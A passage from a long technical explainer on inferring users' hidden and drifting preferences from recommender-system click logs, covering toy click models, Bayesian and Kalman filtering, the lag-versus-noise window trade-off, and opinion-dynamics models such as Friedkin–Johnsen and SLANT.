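# Inferring hidden user preferences from gradual changes in behaviour, and the assumptions this requires

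## What is being inferred, and why look at change over time?

A recommender system is software that chooses the few articles, videos or products a person sees next from a stock too large to browse. The company running it logs what appeared on the screen and what the person did, but not what the person wanted or believed. Researchers in machine learning and control theory have tried to infer those wants and beliefs from the logs, often using long records in which behaviour changes gradually. This inference rests on assumptions that are easier to see in a toy case with a single reader than on a real platform.

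### One reader, one issue

Suppose the reader has an opinion on a proposed law, meaning a hidden position x between −1 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly for). Each article the system shows her has a position p on the same scale, and she clicks on it with probability 1/2 + xp/2. A firm supporter always clicks on a firmly supportive article and never on a firmly hostile one. A reader with x = 0 clicks on any article with probability 1/2.

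Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, use this rule with articles that are either wholly for or wholly against. They took the formula from earlier work and defend it as common sense. Readers are more likely to click on articles on their own side, and certain to click when they agree completely. The probability never falls as the match improves, and the rule is the same for both sides. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, also allow values of p in between, for which the formula gives slightly odd results. A mild supporter with x = 0.3 clicks on a wholly favourable article (p = 1) 65 per cent of the time, but on one that matches her own view exactly (p = 0.3) only about 55 per cent of the time. The rule is still good enough to show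 how the inference works.

### Hidden state, dynamics, choice model

The hidden state is everything unobserved about a user that drives their later behaviour. In the toy case it is just x, the reader's opinion. On a real platform it includes much more. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) separates lasting preferences from short-lived intents, and *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) adds the user's satisfaction with the service. A preference is the part of the hidden state that ranks items for the user at a given time. In the toy case, the reader's preference follows from her opinion, since anyone with x above zero ranks supportive articles over hostile ones.

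The dynamics are the rule by which the hidden state changes from one step to the next. Rossi and colleagues make the reader's next opinion a weighted average of her starting opinion, her current opinion and the position of the article she has just received. If those weights are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and a reader who starts at x = 0.2 receives only articles with p = 1, her opinion drifts towards 0.6 and reaches about 0.55 after a hundred articles. Rossi and colleagues assume that the headline alone affects her opinion, whether or not she clicks. They chose to have every headline affect her equally so that any slant in the path of her opinion must come from a slant in what the system shows.

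The choice model is the rule that turns a preference and the items on offer into a probability for each choice. For the single reader, it is the click formula. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) covers the more usual case, where a user picks from a slate, the set of items on the screen at one moment. In its simulations, the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with the item's fit to the user's current preference.

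The analyst has a sequence of slates and choices. The slates make up the user's exposure, meaning what she was shown as distinct from what she chose. A recommender policy is the rule that uses the history so far to pick each slate, so yesterday's clicks shape today's exposure. Most policies aim at engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, likes and watch time. Rossi and colleagues measure it as the share of articles the reader clicks on. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that companies choose these signals as indicators of value, though the signals will not match any particular value in every case.

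### Why ten clicks settle little

When the reader sees an article with p = 1, she clicks with probability 0.6 if x = 0.2 and 0.8 if x = 0.6. If she clicks on eight articles out of ten, that outcome is (0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)² ≈ 2.5 times as probable if x = 0.6 as if x = 0.2. This is weak evidence for x = 0.6, and a reader with x = 0.2 would click on eight or more out of ten about one time in six. Eighty clicks in a hundred raise the factor to the tenth power, which is about 9,400.

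Observing more clicks also makes the estimate of a user's opinion more precise. Solving the click formula for x turns a click rate of 80 per cent into an opinion of 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.25 after ten articles and 0.08 after a hundred. Because a single click is too poor a measurement to give an opinion, the system that Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe holds the position of its recommendations fixed for a while and pools the clicks.

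Inference is harder on real platforms. Mladenov and colleagues, who worked at Google, describe the effect of the hidden state on any one observed action as often small and very noisy. If the click rates for two opinions were 61 and 60 per cent, reaching odds of 9,400 to 1 would take about 44,000 articles.

### When the reader changes along the way

Reading 44,000 articles would take months or years, and x is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Suppose it moves in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.6 over the hundred articles. The expected number of clicks is now 70. An analyst who assumes the opinion is fixed will treat the early clicks as evidence of the reader's current opinion, although they reflect the opinion she held at the time. The analyst will estimate x at 0.4, which was correct only briefly, midway through. If asked to choose between 0.2 and 0.6, the same analyst will favour 0.2 by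 about 1.9 to 1, even though x is now 0.6.

The change is also hard to detect. The first fifty articles should bring 32.5 clicks and the last fifty 37.5, a gap of 5, but chance alone makes such a gap vary by about 4.5. If the same change is spread over a thousand articles, the expected gap between the halves is 50 clicks and the chance variation is about 14, so the change is much easier to detect. A long record therefore helps both by averaging out the noise in each click and by making a slow trend visible.

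The obvious remedy is to discard old clicks. Averaging only the last r clicks leaves a random error, which shrinks as r grows, and an error from lag, which grows with r. For a reader whose preference moves 0.004 per article, the sum of the two is smallest at about 34 articles, where it is near 0.2. If her preference moves ten times more slowly, the best window is about 160 articles and the error falls below 0.1. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the general form of this trade-off. When the source of the data can change by at most Δ per step, the best window is proportional to Δ to the power −2/3, and the error bound at that window is proportional to the cube root of Δ. Halving the bound therefore requires a person who changes eight times more slowly. The result also assumes independent observations, and this assumption fails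 when a recommender picks each article based on earlier clicks.

Something like this trade-off appears in commercial data. In *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave several recommendation models longer and longer histories. One model, which retrieves relevant items from the user's past, did worse when the history grew from 100 items to 1,000. It placed the user's actual next item among its top five guesses 7.3 per cent less often on the KuaiRec video data and 33.7 per cent less often on shopping data from Taobao. Two others, which process the whole history, did not improve notably with the extra length. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to outdated or irrelevant items. Only outdated items would imply that the user had changed, so the experiment is consistent with preference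 drift but does not establish it.

### Three reasons for the same fall in clicks

Suppose the reader's click rate drops from 80 per cent to 60. Her opinion may have slid from 0.6 to 0.2 while the articles stayed at p = 1. Or her opinion stayed the same and the system began showing her milder articles, with p = 1/3. Or both stayed the same, but she got busy and now clicks three quarters as often as before. All three produce the same change in behaviour, but only the first is a preference shift, meaning a change in the preference itself. The second is a change in exposure.

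An analyst with a log of what the system showed can check whether it showed milder articles. Telling the persuaded reader from the busy one takes different evidence, such as their responses to a few hostile articles. At p = −1, the persuaded reader clicks 40 per cent of the time and the busy one 15 per cent. In practice, the changes also occur together and affect one another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) represents preference and behaviour as influencing each other, since acting in a certain way can create a taste for it, and the surrounding options as influencing both.

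A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. When the reader's general readiness to click is also unknown, her opinion is identifiable with articles from both sides but not with p = 1 articles alone.

### Why the answer has to be right

In value learning, a system learns what people want from evidence and acts on what it has learned. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is their ultimate source of information about them. Recommenders are a natural place to try this, and *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) lists interactive value learning among the ways to bring them closer to human values. If such a system infers the wrong preferences,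 it gives people the wrong things. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and optimise for them. A recommender can also shift a person's opinion towards its own mistaken estimate. For example, when the reader at x = 0.2 happens to click on eight articles in ten, the system puts her at 0.6 and from then on shows her only p = 1. Under the dynamics above, her opinion climbs towards 0.6, and her later clicks support an estimate that was wrong when the system made it.

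### What the inference has to assume

Inferring what users want from their clicks requires assuming that we know how preferences lead to choices, that preferences change slowly and follow the same dynamics across users, that users are shown varied content, and that their behaviour reflects what they want.

Carroll and colleagues call a known choice model "almost a necessity". Standard algorithms can learn a choice rule and the dynamics together, but only if the analyst knows the dimension of the hidden state beforehand and the state changes linearly. Carroll and colleagues expect neither condition to hold for real users. In the toy case, if the true click probability is 1/2 + xp/4, a 60 per cent click rate on p = 1 articles means an opinion of 0.4 instead of 0.2. A wrong choice model made predictions of users' choices worse in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, but it would not do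 so in the toy case. If the opinion stays fixed, both formulas, each with its own estimate of that opinion, predict every click equally well.

Mladenov and colleagues cite evidence of slow change from large experiments. Varying the quality and number of advertisements altered people's readiness to click over months, and more diverse recommendations on YouTube changed engagement at a similar pace. However, these results describe populations, and Mladenov and colleagues concede that individuals may change much less smoothly. If a thousand users each changed their minds overnight, but on different nights, the average would still change gradually.

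One person's record is rarely long enough to reveal how that person changes, so records from many users have to be pooled on the assumption that they all change according to the same rules. Carroll and colleagues, for example, trained a single model on 7,500 simulated histories of only ten steps each. Pooling can mislead when people react in opposite ways. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that some models of opinion include a backfire effect. If some readers move towards the views they see and others move away from them, the changes could cancel out on average, and articles would appear to have no effect.

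Varied exposure made it possible to tell the busy reader from the persuaded one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state a version of this requirement as a formal condition called persistent excitation. To learn how recommendations move opinions across a network, the system must vary its recommendations in enough independent directions, and their system adds a little random noise to ensure that it does. Carroll and colleagues similarly hope for logs from many different policies, since a model trained under one policy has to predict what people would do under another.

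The assumption that behaviour reflects what people want is the least technical and probably the weakest. Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a revealed preference. Franklin and colleagues object that people are not fully rational, and they point to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot yield both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality without normative assumptions. Ordinary observers seem to know that choices are an imperfect guide to preferences. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people watched an agent go to a donut shop more often than elsewhere, and they inferred its preferences from how it seemed to plan rather than assuming that its most frequent choice was its favourite. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from CHAI, a research centre on AI and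 human preferences, summarises an article that makes a similar argument about recommenders, that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want. Carroll and colleagues define a preference as whatever drives a choice at the moment of choosing, and they doubt that their own definition captures what a person wants in the long term.

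## How does an algorithm track a preference that drifts?

The problem is simplest when the analyst already knows the choice model and the dynamics and must infer only the hidden state. The analyst assigns a probability to every opinion the reader might hold, then uses the rules of probability to update them all after each response. Engineers have used this method, called Bayesian filtering, since the 1960s to track aircraft and spacecraft from noisy measurements, and it needs little change to track a reader's opinion.

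### Predict, then update

Each revision starts with a prediction. The analyst works out how the reader may have changed since the last article and moves probability between opinions accordingly. Then comes the update. The analyst multiplies the probability of each opinion by the chance that a reader who held it would have responded as this one did, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1 again. If b(x) is the current probability of opinion x, and T(x′ | x) is the chance that x turns into x′ in one step, the recursion is

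predicted b(x′) = Σₓ T(x′ | x) · b(x)

new b(x′) ∝ P(response | x′, article) · predicted b(x′)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the reader's opinion is either 0.2 or 0.6 and has a 5 per cent chance of switching before each article. All articles have p = 1, so she clicks with probability 0.6 if her opinion is 0.2, and 0.8 if it is 0.6. The analyst currently thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the reader's opinion is 0.6, and the reader then ignores the next two articles.

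The predicted probability that her opinion is 0.6 at the first article is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. She ignores the article, which has probability 0.2 if her opinion is 0.6 and 0.4 if it is 0.2. The updated probability that her opinion is 0.6 is therefore (0.77 × 0.2) / (0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.4) ≈ 0.63. For the second article the prediction is 0.61, and after she ignores that one too the probability falls to 0.44, so the analyst now considers 0.2 slightly more likely.

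An observer who treated her opinion as fixed would have gone from 0.80 to 0.50, which is not very different. The two methods differ more over long records. If she had first clicked on fifty articles in a row, that observer would hold odds of about seven million to one for x = 0.6, and she would have to ignore 23 articles in a row to overturn them. In the filter, each prediction step moves a little probability back to 0.2. No number of clicks can keep the probability of 0.6 above 0.87, and three ignored articles in a row are then enough to make 0.2 the more likely value. The filter therefore discounts old evidence without a separate rule for discarding it, but it does so too fast or too slowly if the assumed 5 per cent is wrong.

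### Looking back

Filtering estimates the present state from the record so far, while smoothing estimates a past state from the whole record, including what happened afterwards. When the reader ignored the first article, the filter gave x = 0.6 a probability of 0.63. A reader at 0.6 at that moment would ignore the next article with probability 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.21, and a reader at 0.2 would do so with probability 0.39. The reader did ignore it, so weighting the two states by these probabilities lowers the earlier estimate from 0.63 to 0.47.

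A live recommender can only filter, because it has to choose the next set of recommendations before later responses exist. A researcher who wants to know when a user changed her mind, or whether she changed before or after the recommendations did, should smooth.

The two-opinion reader is modelled with a small hidden Markov model, which has a finite list of hidden states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each response depends only on the current state and what the person saw. The same arithmetic works for two hundred opinions, but it becomes impractical when the hidden state has many parts. Ten topics with twenty possible positions each give about ten trillion combinations, and the filter needs a probability for each one.

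The Kalman filter avoids the list altogether. It assumes that the state changes linearly, that each measurement is a linear function of the state, and that the random part of both follows a normal distribution. The analyst's probabilities then always form a bell curve, and it is enough to keep its mean m and variance v. For an opinion that wanders at random, with step variance q and measurement variance r, one round goes as follows:

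- Prediction: v rises to v + q, because the opinion may have moved.
- Gain: K = (v + q) / (v + q + r), the share of any surprise to accept.
- Update: m moves to m + K(y − m), where y is the new measurement, and the variance shrinks to (1 − K)(v + q).

The error in a single click is far from normally distributed, but a batch of 25 clicks gives a measurement of the user's opinion with a variance of about 0.04 and roughly normal error. With a current estimate of m = 0.2, a variance of v = 0.01 and a drift variance of q = 0.002, the gain is (0.01 + 0.002)/(0.01 + 0.002 + 0.04), or about 0.23. If the next batch points to an opinion of 0.6, the estimate moves from 0.2 to 0.29, and the algorithm attributes most of the 0.4 difference to noise.

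Outside these special cases, exact filtering is usually intractable, as Mladenov and colleagues point out, so practitioners approximate it. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* uses a common approximation called the particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the person's history, weights each by how well it fits the latest response, and occasionally replaces the poor guesses with copies of the good ones.

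### From positions to vectors to prose

Political scientists have tracked hidden opinions in this way for decades. In 2002 Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn estimated the positions of US Supreme Court justices from their votes, letting each justice's position take a random step from one term to the next. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's scores for members of Congress allow a legislator's position to move in a straight line over a career. The cases and bills also change over time, as do the items in recommender logs, so if the justices and the cases all moved equally far to the right, the votes would look the same.

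Researchers brought the idea to recommender systems through factor models, which give each user and each film a short list of numbers and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Yehuda Koren's TimeSVD++ lets parts of this model vary with time. In *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018) review that line of work and ask which parts drift. A viewer may come to care more about genre than about language, start favouring drama over comedy, or become a more lenient rater, giving a five where she once gave a three. The first two are changes in preference, but the third is a change in how she turns a preference into a rating, which belongs to the choice model. Zafari and colleagues found that the pattern of drift depended heavily on the dataset, so an analyst cannot assume in advance that taste drifts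 while leniency stays stable.

In most current systems, nobody defines the user's state in advance. A small example is the recommender in *RecSim NG*, a simulation toolkit from Google (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). It passes the last 15 items a simulated user consumed through a neural network, which outputs a list of numbers that serves as the estimate of the user's state. Training adjusts the network to raise total engagement over a hundred steps. The simulated users' interests change in response to what they consume, but the recommender contains no assumptions about interests or about why behaviour changes.

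This is still filtering in a loose sense, since the network compresses a history into something useful for the next decision. It often works well, and the designer doesn't have to specify dynamics that may be wrong. But the numbers have no assigned meaning. The designer could scramble them and adjust the later layers to unscramble them without changing any recommendation, so no particular number represents "interest in politics". When the list of numbers changes from March to June, an analyst cannot tell whether the user's preferences shifted, or her mood, her free time, or just the items she was offered. The analyst also cannot hold her preferences fixed and estimate what she would have picked from another slate, because the model does not represent them separately. And because training rewards engagement, the list keeps whatever helps to predict or raise engagement, whether or not it reflects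 how she ranks items.

*RecSim NG* includes a second example, in which the model of each simulated user has named parts: fixed interests, a satisfaction level that rises or falls as recommendations improve or worsen, and a personal sensitivity that sets the size of those changes. The fitting procedure recovered the true interests and sensitivities, but it had two large advantages. The fitted model had the same structure as the one that produced the data, and the experimenters gave it each user's satisfaction level directly.

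Named states can also work at full scale. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a YouTube system that keeps explicit probabilities over a set of user intents and revises them as it fills each position on the page. In live tests, it raised the number of daily users and their overall enjoyment. Those gains show that the named intents were useful for recommending, but not that users actually had those intents.

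A newer option is to write the state in words. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues train a language model to revise a summary of a user's preferences in light of her latest choices. This has the same form as the recursion above, with prose in place of probabilities. Updating in stages loses little, as the staged summaries averaged 73.2 per cent over nine tests, against 75.1 for summaries made from the whole history at once. A person can read such a summary, correct it, or take it to another service. However, a model that used the raw history did better than the summaries when the only goal was to predict the next choice of book, film or news story.

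A written summary of a user's preferences is easier to interpret than a filter's numerical state, but it doesn't show how much weight each observation received. The Kalman filter has an explicit gain, so the analyst can see how far one odd evening of viewing will move the estimate and why. A summariser has no such number, and its summaries may sound as confident after three clicks as after three thousand. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls separating stable signal from transient noise the key challenge for systems that follow changing preferences. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) makes a related distinction between stable preferences and situational ones, which depend on the context. In a filter, this distinction comes from the dynamics, because the designer has to specify how fast each part of the state can change.

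### What slowness contributes

How much slow change helps follows from the trade-off between random error and lag in a moving average. Count a click as +1 and an ignored article as −1. With p = 1 the average response is then x itself, and near x = 0 each response has a variance of about 1. If x moves by d per article, the average of the last n responses lags by about dn/2, and its total squared error is about

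1/n + (dn/2)²

and it is smallest at n = (2/d²)^(1/3).

For d = 0.001, the best window is 126 responses and the typical error is 0.11. For d = 0.01, the best window is 27 responses and the typical error is about 0.24. A tenfold increase in drift speed therefore a little more than doubles the error, in line with Mazzetto and Upfal's cube-root law.

Whether drift counts as slow depends on how much the preference changes between responses. Suppose two readers' preferences both move by 0.4 over a year. One reader clicks or declines once a week, so d is about 0.008 and the best window gives an error of about 0.22, more than half the change the analyst hopes to see. The other responds to twenty articles a day, so d is about 0.00005 and the error is 0.04, small enough for the analyst to see the change clearly.

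The error depends on the direction of the drift as well as its speed. If the steps of 0.001 go up or down at random instead of always the same way, they largely cancel. The best window then grows to about 1,700 responses, and the error falls from 0.11 to about 0.03, which is a bigger difference than the tenfold change in speed made in this example. An analyst therefore needs an assumption about whether preferences keep moving in the same direction, as well as the assumption that they "change slowly".

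A window is also a crude way to track steady drift, because it treats the reader's preference as constant within the window. An analyst who is confident that the preference is changing at a constant rate can fit a straight line through the responses and use its value at the latest response as the estimate. This estimate has about four times the random variance of a plain average of the same responses, but it has no lag, so the analyst can use a much longer record. With d = 0.001, a line through the last thousand responses reduces the error to about 0.06. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the rate is constant. If the preference stopped changing some time ago, the line will overshoot it.

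### Evidence that users respond over months

The most careful measurements of slow change come from advertising. The main obstacle is that showing people more advertisements immediately increases clicks, because there is more to click on. Any change in the people themselves is much smaller, and ordinary seasonal variation in the immediate effect can hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who worked on Google's search advertising, report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they found it basically impossible to correct for this variation by modelling, so they changed the experiment instead.

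One group of browsers received altered advertising, typically for about three months, while a control group received the usual advertising. Both groups then received identical advertising, so any remaining difference had to come from what the first group had seen earlier. To follow the change as it happened, the team also gave the altered advertising to a fresh random set of browsers each day and compared them with the browsers that had been receiving it all along. Both sets saw the same advertising that day, so they differed only in what they had seen before.

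People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level after each of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Exponential curves with a single common rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Better advertisements made people more willing to click, and worse ones less willing. The effect was strong enough on phones that Google cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years.

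Comparing how people with different histories respond to the same exposure isolates a change in the hidden state without requiring a choice model. It does not show which part of the hidden state changed. Someone who has seen many poor advertisements may have learned that ads are rarely worth a click, which changes her beliefs about advertisements but not what she wants to buy.

The exponential curve is a population average, so it does not rule out sudden changes in individuals. If each person stopped noticing advertisements all at once, with the same small chance every day, the share who had stopped would follow an exponential curve exactly. An analyst therefore cannot use these experiments to decide whether to track one person with a Kalman filter or with a model of jumps.

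The slow response on YouTube that Mladenov and colleagues cite comes from *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018). Wilhelm and colleagues introduced a method for making recommended videos less alike, and engagement rose in both the short and long term. Users reacted sooner at Pinterest. According to an April 2026 engineering post quoted by sysdesign-wiki, removing the component that diversifies the feed increased saves on the first day but reduced them by the second week. The Pinterest engineers add that less varied engagement leads the system to show even less varied content, so part of the decline may reflect a change in what users were shown.

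### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov and colleagues based a model on the advertising evidence to find out why standard learning methods struggle with users who change slowly. The model has two kinds of item, Choc, which is immediately appealing but gradually lowers the user's satisfaction, and Kale, which is less appealing but gradually raises it. The hidden state is the user's satisfaction, measured between 0 and 1.

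Satisfaction depends on a running tally of past recommendations. At every step, the old tally shrinks by 10 per cent, then a Kale adds 1 or a Choc subtracts 1. Satisfaction is 1/(1 + e^(−tally/4)). Average engagement is 8 times satisfaction for a Choc and 2 times satisfaction for a Kale, and actual engagement varies randomly around that average by about 0.5.

If the system serves only Kale, the tally settles at 10, satisfaction at 0.92 and engagement at about 1.85. If it serves only Choc, satisfaction falls to 0.08 and engagement to 0.6, even though Choc is more engaging than Kale at any given level of satisfaction. But a single Choc served when satisfaction is at 0.92 yields engagement of 7.4 and lowers satisfaction only to 0.88. The next Kale then yields 1.76 instead of 1.85. With noise of 0.5, the system would need a few hundred comparisons to detect that loss of 0.09 reliably.

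The best recommender policy serves Kale when satisfaction is below some threshold and Choc when it is above. Finding the threshold is hard because the long-run values of the two actions are close at every level of satisfaction. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the system's reading of satisfaction, the learned values became almost indistinguishable over most of the range, and the resulting policies were very poor.

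Mladenov and colleagues trace the trouble to a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is an action's advantage, which is how much more long-run engagement it brings than the next best action. The noise comes from the system's imperfect summary of the user's history. If the summary mispredicts the next state by up to ε, the estimated value of an action can be wrong by as much as εr/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest engagement possible in one step and γ is the weight the system gives to the next step relative to the present one. A system that looks about a hundred steps ahead has γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 10,000 times εr. Any advantage smaller than twice the bound can come out with the wrong sign. To calculate the ratio, they divide the largest advantage anywhere by the largest one below that threshold, and subtract 1. The ratio is zero when estimation error could overturn every decision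 and infinite when it could overturn none.

Their remedy is to hold each action for several steps. The toy case shows why this helps. Under Rossi and colleagues' dynamics, one article with p = 1 moves the reader from 0.2 to 0.208 and raises her click rate by 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice. A hundred such articles in a row raise her click rate from 60 to about 77 per cent.

A system that commits to Choc or Kale for k steps repeats a wrong choice k times, while the error in its estimate of the user stays the same size. With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, a constant advantage of one action over the other grows by a factor of 4.9. However, the system reacts more slowly when the user changes. Mladenov and colleagues prove that the loss from holding actions is at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where L is the most that the value of an action can change in one step. When the user changes slowly, L is small,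 and as L approaches zero, the policy that holds its actions becomes as good as the best unrestricted one. Their proof needs the assumption of gradual change to keep this loss small.

In simulations, holding each action for three or five steps improved performance by up to almost a factor of two. A gentler version, which penalises the system each time it switches actions, gave smaller gains, and too large a penalty did worse than none. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that holding actions had the larger effect partly because it also produces better training data. Long runs of one item presumably move users' satisfaction to levels that a random mixture seldom reaches. On a real platform, collecting such data would mean pushing users towards those levels.

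### When preferences jump

A method tuned for slow drift handles sudden change badly. Sixty-three responses after a jump, the estimate from the 126-response window calculated above has moved only halfway to the new value. A Kalman filter with a small gain has the same problem, because it treats a large prediction error as noise. Jumps call for a different model, in which the preference usually stays constant but occasionally switches to a new value.

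*Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* uses such dynamics. The system first learns from old data how a few types of user respond to each item. It assumes that the current user behaves like one of these types at any moment and sometimes switches to another. The predict-and-update recursion gives the probability of each type. At every step the system draws a type at random according to those probabilities and recommends the item that suits that type best, so it experiments more when no type is clearly the most probable. The model assumes that recommendations do not affect the switching, which rules out the kind of influence described by the Choc-Kale model.

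In one simulation with five user types and five items, the user switched type every 200 rounds over a total of 2,000. The filter lost far less reward than its rivals, including methods that compare the last 50 responses with the previous 50 and restart learning when the difference is large. The filter never has to restart, because after a switch it only has to find out which of the five known types it is now facing. However, some change detectors have better proven guarantees. The bound on their total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the filter's grows with the number of rounds to the power 2/3. The paper describes the filter's bound as conservative, so the case for the filter rests on the experiments.

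A test with film ratings gave the same ranking, but no real person's taste changed in it. The experimenters made each changeable "superuser" by picking five people from the MovieLens dataset and switching between them. This guarantees jumps between well-separated types, as the method assumes. Someone who drifts from comedy to drama over two years would spend most of that time between types.

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also studies abrupt change, but in the preferences of an artificial agent. In a simulated queue, the agent's five objectives are getting ahead, saving time, being fair to others, saving energy and meeting a deadline. Events such as a burst of new arrivals or a sudden loss of energy change which objectives should count most, and nobody tells the agent the right weights.

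Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference, works in a loop:

1. A neural network reads the last three states and outputs a probability distribution over the weights.
2. The agent draws eight candidate sets of weights from it.
3. It keeps the set under which it expects the highest weighted return.
4. It acts on that set, and training later adjusts both the network and the behaviour.

Further terms in the training keep the weights from swinging about and align them with the returns the agent is actually getting.

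In the queue, the agent got its food in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent for the best of the main comparison methods. In a maze with shrinking deadlines and new hazards, it succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, while those methods succeeded in about 1 per cent or fewer. Two other agents had higher success rates in both tasks. One was rewarded only for success and reached 47 per cent in the queue and 61 per cent in the maze, but it did badly on the other objectives. The other received signals about the events and adjusted its weights by a prepared rule, reaching 49 and 63 per cent. The first agent therefore gained much of the benefit of those signals from a very short history, at least in small simulated worlds with drastic events.

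Cao and colleagues' results do not show that their method can find a person's preferences, because it does not observe anyone's choices. A filter for the reader multiplies the probability of each possible preference by the probability of her choice given that preference. Their update instead favours the weights under which recent returns look best, and a further training term discourages the agent from putting weight on objectives it cannot currently attain. This is sensible for an agent deciding what to pursue, but applied to a user, it would attribute to her whatever preference the available items happened to satisfy.

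## How are hidden opinions recovered from clicks and posts?

A filter needs a model of how the hidden state changes over time, and many such models exist for opinions. Social scientists have proposed rules for how people influence one another since the 1950s, though they mostly used them in simulations with no data. More recently, researchers have assumed the form of such a rule and used records of clicks and posts to estimate the rest, such as what each person thinks and how strongly people influence one another.

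### Adding friends to the reader

The reader in Rossi and colleagues' model has only her own past and the articles to go on. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, she also has friends. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add recommendations to it. For user i, the rule is

new xᵢ = (1 − gᵢ − sᵢ) · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ + gᵢ pᵢ + sᵢ dᵢ

- aᵢⱼ is the weight user i gives to user j's current opinion xⱼ. She also gives some weight to her own opinion, and all her weights add up to 1.
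- pᵢ is the position of the item the system recommends to her, and gᵢ is how strongly recommendations move her.
- dᵢ is a fixed outside influence, often her initial opinion, and sᵢ is how strongly it holds her.

Setting g to zero and d to the initial opinion gives back the original model. Removing the friends instead gives Rossi and colleagues' rule.

Suppose the reader's current and initial opinions are both 0.2. She gives weight 0.5 to her own current opinion, 0.3 to that of a friend at −0.4 and 0.2 to that of a friend at 0.8, so the weighted average is 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.14. With g = 0.1, s = 0.2 and an article at p = 1, her new opinion is 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.238. The article contributed 0.1 to this total, while her friends' opinions slightly lowered it. If her friends' opinions and the articles never changed, she would settle at about 0.26.

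The behaviour of a user's friends is also evidence about her opinion. But friends make the inference harder too, because a thousand users have up to a million unobserved weights aᵢⱼ.

### Posts as noisy readings

De, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and Forecasting Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, built a model of Twitter users called SLANT. A user's opinion stays hidden until she posts, and each post is a noisy reading of it. Between her posts, the accounts she follows move her opinion. At time t it is

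x(t) = α + Σᵢ aᵢ mᵢ e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here α is the opinion she started with. The sum runs over all earlier posts by accounts she follows, where mᵢ is the sentiment of post i, tᵢ is its time and aᵢ is its author's influence on her. The rate ω sets how fast influence fades. If α is 0.2 and a friend with influence 0.3 posts something with sentiment 0.8, her opinion jumps by 0.24, to 0.44. With ω = 0.1 per hour, it falls to 0.29 after ten hours.

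Given ω and the friends' posts, the only unknowns in her opinion are α and one weight per friend. If the noise in her posts is normally distributed, a least-squares regression of her posts' sentiment on each friend's faded posts gives the most likely values. Each user can be fitted separately, so the calculation is fast. One machine fitted the model to ten million simulated posts by a million users in 20 minutes.

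The model relies on the strong assumption that every influence wears off and the opinion always returns towards α. A user who slowly changes her mind for good doesn't fit this assumption. The model would attribute her shift to whichever friends happened to post more on that side, or treat it as noise. The sum also includes every post by the accounts she follows, whether or not it appeared on her screen.

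De and colleagues tested SLANT on five sets of tweets about events such as elections and film releases, fitting it to the first 90 per cent of each set and predicting the rest. Its squared error was often about a tenth that of six earlier methods. However, the test measured how well the methods predicted the sentiment scores that a text-analysis program gave to later tweets, and the users' actual opinions were unknown. In datasets where most users posted on the same side, SLANT almost never predicted the wrong side, but always guessing the majority side would have done well there too.

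### Turning a simulation into a likelihood

In bounded confidence models, people influence each other only if their opinions are already close. In 2005 Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard added a second threshold, beyond which contact pushes opinions further apart (the backfire effect). Suppose the two thresholds are 0.6 and 1.1, and each contact closes or widens the gap by a tenth. A reader at 0.2 who hears from someone at 0.5 moves to 0.23. Someone at −0.7 has no effect on her, and someone at −1 pushes her to 0.32.

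Jager and Amblard's model is a simulation, with no formula for the probability of a given record. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi, 2020) provides one. It replaces the sharp thresholds with S-shaped curves, so contacts on the wrong side of a threshold become unlikely instead of impossible. It also adds actions, such as posting in a particular Reddit community. Each community covers a range of opinions, and users mostly post in communities whose range includes their own.

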